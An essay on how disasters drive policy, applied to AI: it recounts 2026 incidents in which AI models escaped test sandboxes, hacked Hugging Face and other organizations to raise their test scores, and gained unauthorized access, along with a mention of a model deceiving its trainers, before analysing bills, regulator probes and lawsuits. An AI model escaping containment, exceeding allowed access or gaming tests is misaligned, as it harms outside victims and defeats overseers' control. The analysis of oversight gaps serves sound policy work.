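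Birkland's explanation is that no popular movement campaigns for action on earthquakes or hurricanes, so progress depends on experts. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local boosters were still denying the danger. Structural engineers organized later. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, experts produced a huge study for the National Academy of Sciences and the first ideas for a national policy. They kept attention on the subject through a California earthquake in 1971 and a catastrophic one in China, and found allies in Senator Alan Cranston and Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977, thirteen years after the Alaska earthquake. There were fewer hurricane specialists, and Congress did not create a comparable program for wind until 2004.

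Birkland lists other differences between the two hazards besides organization. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane, so the public dreads it less and relies on evacuation. Engineers can strengthen a building against earthquakes, but reducing hurricane damage often means telling people where they can't build. Large earthquakes also kept striking California, so one state had repeated chances to learn. A comparison of two hazards can't show which difference mattered most. Hurricane Andrew, which devastated part of Florida in 1992, suggests that a bad enough storm can make up for weak organization. Florida changed its building code and its enforcement, and set up a catastrophe fund. But Birkland knew of no other hurricane that had influenced state policy as much.

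The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed the law less than the big earthquakes did, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides over nuclear power. AI resembles nuclear power and oil more than earthquakes, because large companies have a direct interest in how it is regulated. Advocates as well organized as the seismologists could still face corporate opposition that the seismologists did not.

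### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for about fourteen years. One of the main disputes was whether federal law should preempt the states' own liability rules, which the House wanted and influential senators opposed. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final version in either chamber. The act left the state rules in place, raised the limits on shipowners' liability, provided for a cleanup fund of up to $1 billion, and required new tankers to have double hulls.

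Birkland credits public outrage at visible damage. Television showed birds and sea otters covered in oil, and viewers knew which company owned the ship. But the outrage would have achieved less if Congress had needed to draft a bill from scratch. Its members had argued over versions of the bill for so long that they knew which disputes they had to settle. They were reminded of the problem that June, when three more vessels spilled oil in American waters within about a day of each other.

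In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days, releasing more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The 1990 Act generally capped damages from an offshore well at $75 million. In July 2010 the House passed a bill that would have removed the cap and tightened drilling rules, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the civil fines to the Gulf states but left the cap in the statute.

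Opponents in the Senate argued that without a cap only the largest oil companies could afford to drill. BP, which was responsible for the well, promised to pay claims above the limit, so legislators had less reason to hurry. The administration reorganized the agency that regulated drilling and wrote new rules without waiting for Congress. Advocates who looked only at legislation would miss part of the response, although a later administration can undo agency rules more easily than a statute.

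School shootings show the same problem in a more extreme form. DeLeo and colleagues note that these shootings dominate the agenda but seldom change policy, because on a bitterly contested subject each side heavily promotes its own account of the cause. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bipartisan proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

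### Laws written for the last accident

Legislators who do act tend to fix whatever has just failed. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked schools, and about a month later California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. Engineers already knew that hospitals could collapse too, but California didn't pass a similar law for them until 1973, two years after another earthquake wrecked some of them.

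The Oil Pollution Act had the same weakness. Congress had focused on tankers because a tanker had run aground. The Act's double-hull rule made tankers safer but did nothing to prevent leaks from wells. Twenty years later, its low cap on damages from offshore wells turned out to be one of its most serious faults.

DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone learned from a disaster. Many such laws give existing programs more money without any evaluation of whether they work. Advocates who want to use an accident well therefore need a proposal that covers the wider danger and an explanation of why legislators should go beyond the accident they have just seen.

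### The argument over warning shots

Many people who worry about AI expect it to cause smaller disasters before a catastrophe. Some hope that the public will then accept rules that now seem extreme. Those who plan for such warning shots recommend keeping proposals ready, getting to know officials in advance, and avoiding statements that would damage their credibility before they need it. An election or an alarming but harmless event could also make policymakers listen, so they don't have to hope for harm.

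Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thinks advocates rely far too much on this idea. Elmore considers it callous to hope for a disaster and doubts that people would understand one. They would need to recognize quickly what had happened, already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, and know what to do next.

In one of Elmore's examples, an AI system running the machines in intensive care units decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. Hospitals blame power failures or faulty software updates. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the next story seems less shocking. Elmore says experts have already wasted real warnings. AI safety researchers used to agree that catching an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop, but when an experiment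 at Anthropic produced something like that, they argued about whether it counted. Elmore concludes that advocates should persuade people now, using the evidence they have, and that doing so is also the best preparation for a disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt, raised further doubts in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI would not act so clumsily that people could stop it, so any survivable disaster would probably involve a weaker system. Companies could then use the disaster to argue for building AI faster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they needed better AI to defend against the next one.

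Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a warning that governments failed to act on. Scientists disagreed about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility alone might have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Instead, most of that research continued, and the subject became more partisan. Their other example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. The Iraq example shows that preparation matters, but it is a poor model for advocates because a policy that depends on a misleading account of an accident may lose support when people learn more.

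Others think advocates don't need a disaster. One argument from 2026 is that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because they were unlikely to die in it, whereas uncontrolled AI would threaten them too. They might therefore treat it like a possible war. Governments recognized the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. The nuclear case shows that leaders can take an unseen danger seriously, but they responded by racing to build the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to disarm.

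### What happened at OpenAI and elsewhere

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills in an environment it thought was well isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that improved their test scores.

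The immediate damage was limited, but it could have been much worse if the models had entered a hospital or power grid. Many people called the incident a warning shot. The incident comes close to Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, which includes events that cause little harm but show that greater harm is possible.

Earlier incidents of this kind had drawn much less public reaction. In April Anthropic disclosed that a model it was using internally had gained unauthorized access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. On July 20 OpenAI said it had shut down another internal model that had left its restricted environment. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". The July breach differed mainly in that it had an outside victim, which had already disclosed it publicly.

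At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three other organizations during tests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later filed a report with the European Union (EU) about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the regulators, had discovered that incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Many of these may turn out to be harmless.

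### The official response from July to December

US House members announced two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down or restrict their most powerful systems and to report certain serious incidents to the government. The Department of Homeland Security could order a response to an incident, and fines could reach $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW, in *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), that the breach could be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

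Officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, said on July 31 that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it first used that power in the last week of August. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected them from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

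Congress moved more slowly after the first bills. Two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3, and Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) observed that day that Washington had been slow to respond. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also arranged a closed briefing for lawmakers with Max Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the breach.

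On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had done badly in safety tests. The next day, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, though Walker notes that its terms resembled what they were already doing. On September 30, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

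By mid-October, the FTC had sent subpoenas to both companies (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The companies had also given documents to the European AI Office voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, the nonprofits cited the incidents in their lawsuit against five developers, and the midterm elections changed control of Congress.

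In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Congress had not passed any of the bills.

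### What was already under way

Much of this activity had begun before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

| Response | How it began | What the incidents probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran introduced it in late June | Gave supporters a strong example |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated July 13 | Publicity, and perhaps the timing |
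| FRONTIER Act | Developed from part of an earlier draft bill | Publicity, and perhaps the timing |
| FTC inquiry | Opened before July 21 | Possibly its scope and urgency |
| EU enforcement powers | The AI Act had already set the date | Nothing |
| EU questions about containment | Followed the summer's incidents | Their focus on models escaping |
| Possible formal EU investigations | Followed the summer's incidents | Their main subject |
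| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September | Probably the decision to write it |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of a proposal that existed before the event. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reported that the draft predated Hugging Face's first announcement by three days. Its sponsors cited the breach when they presented the bill on July 23, which made it look like a response. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated July 22, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, but it came from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released earlier. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls that draft the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at a comprehensive AI law.

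This pattern fits Kingdon's theory. Legislators who already had a finished proposal attached it to the new problem within days, while those who started drafting after the breach took about six weeks to produce a bill for standards and best practices. A group that waited until the breach to start drafting would have missed the most intense coverage.

The FTC inquiry is harder to interpret. Walker reports that it was under way before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach can't have caused it. Still, the agency confirmed the inquiry only after a summer of incidents, and issued subpoenas about two weeks later. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, was not an ally of AI safety groups. He had accused AI companies of scaring Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors.

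In Europe, the AI Office would probably have questioned developers about security that autumn even without the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had already said that companies would have to answer the office's requests from August, according to Agence Europe. The EU had also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. But the office asked whether companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of, and the incidents are the obvious reason for that question. Because the enforcement powers were about to take effect, regulators could demand answers within weeks instead of waiting for a new law.

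### How the predictions held up

Elmore's fear of confusion did not come true in July. Within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, the public knew that AI models had carried out the attack and whose models they were, because OpenAI chose to say so. The new California and New York laws on frontier AI require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure of the breach, and that industry lobbying weakened it. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a human attacker, much as the hospitals in Elmore's story blamed the power supply.

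Elmore was also right about preparation. The legislators who responded first were already worried about AI and knew which action they wanted. This suggests that convincing even a few legislators beforehand can be worthwhile. It doesn't prove that public education would have produced a stronger response, since the early bills came from a few members of Congress and their staff.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that people had met earlier warning signs with a collective shrug. The reaction in 2026 was much stronger, though nobody had died. Their prediction that people would disagree about what a warning meant was more accurate. Ferguson, for example, treated talk of danger as a way for large companies to shut out competitors, an argument similar to the one opponents of unlimited liability made after Deepwater Horizon. The White House pledge also fits their prediction that governments might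 do very little in response.

People who think advocates don't need a disaster can point to the bills and investigations that followed an incident with limited damage. They have less evidence for their theory that politicians would act because they believe their own survival is at stake. Trahan and others spoke of escalating accidents, but governments that fear for their survival usually adopt stronger measures than standards for AI agents and voluntary pledges.

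It is too early to call the July breach a failed focusing event. The Oil Pollution Act passed seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and by early December the breach was less than five months old. The other disclosures may also matter more together than any one did alone.

### Gaps in the existing rules and the new bills

The breach exposed a weakness in rules that apply only once a company releases a model. Booth reports that no law governs how securely companies run models internally. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models begin when a company places one on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that it never released. The Act also exempts research. According to Stanciuc, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act covered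 this.

If the Commission opened a case and lost on this point, the ruling would confirm that the riskiest stage of development lay outside the Act. Legislators could change the law, as Congress did after *Ledbetter*, but the companies could rely on the ruling until then. The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

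The AI Kill Switch Act has a different problem, because the ability to shut down a model is useful only if somebody notices that it has escaped. OpenAI's models were active at Hugging Face over a weekend, and an employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. The wiki incident also went unnoticed until outsiders found it. A shutdown rule would do more good if developers also had to monitor models during testing. Reporting rules need thresholds low enough to cover incidents like these, in which the harm was small but the failure was serious.

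All the bills pending in the House will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, almost six months after the Hugging Face breach. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could add rules for internal testing when they do.

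## The 2026 suits to halt frontier AI development

In 2026, Florida and four nonprofits each asked a judge to stop AI companies from building new models, and eight more states sued OpenAI on many of the same grounds as Florida. Meanwhile, four paying subscribers sued several AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. These plaintiffs rely mostly on consumer protection and antitrust laws that are decades older than the technology.

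| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Main question | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Did OpenAI deceive consumers and sell an unsafe product? | Request for a temporary injunction, September 28 |
| Four subscribers | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google | Did the companies illegally agree to slow AI development? | Suit filed in September |
| Eight states | OpenAI | Much the same as in Florida's suit | Suits filed in October |
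| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Is building more capable AI an unlawful or unfair business practice? | Suit filed November 12 |

### Who brought the nonprofits' suit

Three other nonprofits joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund in bringing *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*. Public Citizen is a consumer group founded in 1971, the Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI works on the risks of advanced AI.

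Tyler Whitmer, the president of LASST, is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, though LASST itself is not a plaintiff. The others include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Jason Harrow, who practices in Los Angeles. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice, Whitmer spent more than 15 years at the commercial law firm Quinn Emanuel, and his letters helped win major concessions in OpenAI's restructuring. In these suits he could help choose the defendants, the court and the remedy, whereas LASST had to work with facts other people had chosen when it filed friend-of-the-court briefs.

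The plaintiffs are nonprofits, and none has a personal story like Shelly Parker's in *Heller*. Hugging Face, which an AI agent broke into, could have shown a more obvious injury. But a company that works with AI developers every day has good reason to settle or not to sue at all, while these nonprofits want the court order itself. The statute they chose also doesn't let private plaintiffs recover damages, so the defendants can't end the case by offering to pay for an injury, as they can when a family sues.

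### The nuisance theory

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and a plaintiff can usually rely on that law even if it gives private groups no right to sue. "Unfair" is vaguer, and California's appeal courts have used several tests for it. Some tests weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, while others ask whether it goes against a policy the legislature has already adopted. The nonprofits rely on both the unlawful and the unfair categories, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the complaint.

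The plaintiffs' allegations about public health and the use of property closely follow California's Civil Code, which defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A private group can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury that the rest of the public has not. The nonprofits can try to avoid that requirement by suing under the Unfair Competition Law and showing only that they lost money or property.

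The most helpful California precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against three companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The judges required proof that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove what executives knew, but AI executives have discussed the dangers in public for years. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the others quotes the heads of several defendants. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

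The insurance statement may be the most useful of these to the plaintiffs. Judges usually grant an injunction only if money could not make up for the harm later, and the filing suggests that there might not be enough money. Some of the other quotations are weaker, such as Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. A Hawaii resident had earlier filed a federal suit to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed adequate safety measures. The resident quoted the same remark, but conceded in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking.

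Knowledge of a danger is only part of a nuisance case. When local governments sued for money to remove lead paint, it had already poisoned children. The AI plaintiffs can also prove some past harm. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. None of these incidents comes close to a catastrophe, so the plaintiffs need a judge to accept them as evidence of what more capable models would do.

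They also write that frontier systems are "autonomously breaking the law". An AI agent is not a legal person, so the plaintiffs have to show that a company broke the law. Hacking statutes are hard to apply here because they generally punish people who gain access on purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face. This makes the nuisance theory more important, since a company can create a nuisance without intending harm.

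### The order they want

According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs want to bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of November 12, 2026. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research to make AI more capable.

A company that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so judges try to say exactly what they are forbidding. "More capable" is hard to define. A new model might write better software than the old one but do worse at biology, and a company could improve an existing model's results with better tools or more computing time. The ban on AI-run research would be somewhat clearer, but a judge would still have to decide when an engineer's use of AI agents turns into research that the agents direct.

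The order would also hold each company at the level it had reached on November 12. If Meta's best system was weaker than OpenAI's on that date, Meta could not catch up, while developers outside the suit, such as Microsoft and Amazon, could overtake both. The plaintiffs may accept this in order to reduce the danger, but the judge would have to consider it.

A more serious problem is that the order does not match the plaintiffs' best evidence. Existing models caused the incidents of 2026, and under a freeze the companies could keep running all of them. A judge normally limits an injunction to the harm the plaintiffs have proved. Here, the judge might order companies to monitor agents during tests and check that test environments are isolated. Such an order would be easier to justify and enforce, but it would do little to prevent what the plaintiffs fear most, a permanent loss of control over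 future models.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, even without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused this by suing large numbers of small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over.

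Advocacy groups can meet this requirement by showing that they diverted resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent some 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. California's Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss. A group must have spent the resources to protect a mission it already had, and resources used to prepare the lawsuit don't count.

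This ruling is the main reason it was sensible for the nonprofits to sue in state court. In federal court, their claim that they diverted resources might well fail under the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision against the doctors' groups that opposed an abortion drug. The defendants will also struggle to move the case to federal court. If the only ground for moving a case is that the parties come from different states, federal law generally doesn't allow the move when any defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California.

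The four plaintiffs may not be equally strong on this point. The companies can argue that the Alliance for Secure AI would have spent its money on AI whatever they did, so they caused it no loss. Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative have long worked on other subjects and could more easily point to a project they gave up. A case can normally proceed if one plaintiff has standing, as Dick Heller did because of his gun application, so suing with four different groups is an easy precaution.

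California's attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the same statute without having lost anything. A case by one of them would have avoided the dispute over standing, and judges might have taken a request for such a broad order more seriously from an elected official. The official would probably also have wanted to control the case and might have asked for much less.

### Causation

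The plaintiffs have to connect their losses to each defendant. They say all five companies' models made them divert resources, but the four smaller incidents at the start of the complaint involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other AI companies have disclosed incidents too, but the plaintiffs need evidence that each defendant's conduct made them spend money, not just that its models are dangerous.

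They must also show that the companies' practices create the larger danger. The defendants can argue that any disaster would depend on several later events, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability, a safeguard failing and nobody noticing in time. Justice Stevens objected to a similar "string of contingencies" in *Duke Power*. The summer's incidents help the plaintiffs because models have already escaped test environments that their developers thought were secure. It remains uncertain how much damage a more capable model would do after escaping.

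### One judge and a whole industry

Judges decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law without juries, so a single trial judge in San Francisco would have to weigh the danger of frontier AI against its benefits and then supervise five of the world's largest developers.

Under a doctrine called abstention, California judges may refuse an injunction if it would mean doing a regulator's job, deciding complex economic policy or monitoring the defendants too closely. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents wanted an order enforcing a minimum number of nursing hours per patient. An appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to leave the matter to the state health department. The legislature had already set the number in that case, whereas the AI plaintiffs want a judge to create the standard as well as enforce it.

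The plaintiffs can reply that there is no licensing agency to defer to, but that doesn't answer the argument that legislators should decide whether to stop an industry.

The companies can also point to California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to report certain incidents but does not require them to halt development. California's Supreme Court has held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge conduct the legislature has specifically permitted, but it added that failing to prohibit conduct does not amount to permitting it. The plaintiffs should therefore survive this objection, though a judge might still read the frontier AI law as a sign that legislators considered the subject and preferred reporting rules.

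### Speech and preemption

The companies could argue that the Constitution protects them from an order against developing new models. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but they have also let governments regulate what code does when it runs. A ban aimed at a model's ability to hack computers has a better chance of being upheld than one aimed at what a chatbot writes. But the nonprofits want to forbid development as well as deployment, and the companies can describe development as research and writing that harms nobody until someone uses the result.

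Defendants in California can raise this argument early. A statute meant to protect people from lawsuits over their speech lets them ask the judge to strike claims that arise from protected expression. If the judge refuses, they can usually appeal at once, which could produce a precedent on AI and speech before the plaintiffs have obtained any internal documents. Suits brought only in the public interest are mostly exempt from the statute, and if a judge applies the exemption, the defendants lose the right to an immediate appeal. The nonprofits' decision not to seek money for themselves also helps them qualify for this exemption.

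Preemption is a smaller danger for now. Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI development, so a California ruling would have little federal law to conflict with. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but a president's opinion doesn't override state law. The companies might argue that a California order would interfere with foreign policy, since Trump had agreed that week with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But an agreement to make AI safer does not obviously conflict with an order meant to do the same. A future act of Congress is a greater risk to the plaintiffs.

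### The early reaction and the ways to lose

ABC News said the companies did not immediately respond to its requests for comment. In California, a defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to answer it or ask the judge to dismiss it. Some of the companies' chief executives have supported slowing development, so the companies' lawyers may prefer to argue that the court lacks the power to order a halt, rather than that a halt would be unwise.

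Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have substantial evidence of safety problems but will find it much harder to justify the order they want. In his view, they treat incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict every effect. The comparison is fair, but regulators approve aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them, and nobody does that for frontier AI. The comparison therefore supports a licensing law more than it supports leaving the companies alone.

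If the nonprofits lose, the damage will depend mostly on the judge's reason. A ruling that these four groups had lost no money would do little damage, because a district attorney or a hacked business could still sue. If the judge decided that the question belonged to the legislature, advocates could quote the ruling to lawmakers in Sacramento. A published appellate opinion that the risks of AI are too speculative to be a nuisance would be much worse, since trial courts across California would have to follow it even in cases with better facts. The most damaging result would be a ruling that the Constitution protects AI development.

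If the plaintiffs lose at trial, they can avoid setting a binding precedent by not appealing. They can't prevent an appeal if they win, and the companies would certainly file one.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued on June 1, 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the state's claims, which include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

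At first the suit was mainly about ChatGPT's users, especially children. Florida wanted to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent and from describing ChatGPT as safe. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, welcomed the suit as proof that "No law has an AI exemption." That is true, but it leaves open whether a law against deceiving consumers can stop a company from building something it has not yet sold.

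OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over. The company argued that the case raised a federal question because Florida had cited a federal law on children's online privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied on July 10 that it was suing only under state law and had mentioned the federal statute as an example of what the state law forbids. In September the judge held that complete preemption did not apply and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

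Under the rare doctrine of complete preemption, a state-law claim counts as federal if Congress has thoroughly taken over its subject. Florida's win on this point settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. But the ruling is encouraging for other states because it suggests they can borrow standards from federal law and stay in their own courts. They would probably lose some time, since Florida waited two months for the ruling.

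### The September request and OpenAI's pauses

On September 28, Florida asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*). The state cited the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. It told the court that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast," and quoted OpenAI's own calls for regulation.

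OpenAI had already paused training, so the pause cannot have been a response to the motion. According to Condon, the company announced the pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to another escape on September 20 in its incident report. The company said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

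In August, OpenAI had revealed an earlier two-week pause in some of its development work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had rated an unreleased model called Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause. Florida's original suit was pending by then and may have made OpenAI more cautious. But OpenAI attributed the pause to its own policy and the behavior of its models, and the June suit had concentrated on other problems.

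The September pause could make the injunction harder to get, because OpenAI can say that it has already stopped. Judges are usually skeptical of defendants who stop only after someone sues, since they can start again once the case is over. OpenAI stopped before the motion and for a different reason, but it kept the right to decide when to resume. Florida can argue that an independent check would make a voluntary promise binding.

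Florida made better choices than the nonprofits in two respects. The state does not have to prove that it lost money, and it asked for a condition instead of a complete halt. A judge could require an outside evaluation before a new model without having to rank models by capability. The request is still vague about which guardrails would be enough and who would count as independent. It also depends on claims mostly about deception and harm to users, so a judge could grant the orders about children and advertising and refuse the one about new models.

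For AI safety, the riskiest part of Florida's motion is the request to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and prolonging conversations, which has little to do with catastrophic danger. An order about which words a chatbot may use would raise the speech question that Judge Conway postponed in *Garcia*. If a Florida appeals court answered it in OpenAI's favor, other AI companies would cite the opinion against the nonprofits in San Francisco, even though the nonprofits did not ask to control what models say.

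### The eight states

Other states had been investigating OpenAI since at least June, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating. After the Hugging Face breach, several of the states accused the company, in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated and of running the agent without the filters that normally block risky hacking. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later.

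The eight states sued in their own courts in October. Iowa's separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents has several strengths as a test case. The harm has already happened, OpenAI has admitted the main facts, and the question is whether the company ran a particular test carelessly. A judge could decide that without predicting what future models will do, and the ruling would apply to internal testing, which few existing rules cover.

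Suing in many courts protects the states from a single hostile judge, as it did for the NAACP before *Brown*. It also gives OpenAI several chances to win the first appellate ruling. No single organization can decide which state's case should go first, and each attorney general answers to voters. Uthmeier, Iowa's Brenna Bird and Alabama's Steve Marshall are all Republicans, which makes it harder for the companies to dismiss the state actions as a Democratic campaign. It also gives AI safety groups possible allies whom Congress might hear from before preempting state law.

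### The suit against slowing down

The four subscribers who sued in September want the opposite of what Florida and the nonprofits want. If the companies did agree to slow down, customers paid for products that would have improved faster under competition.

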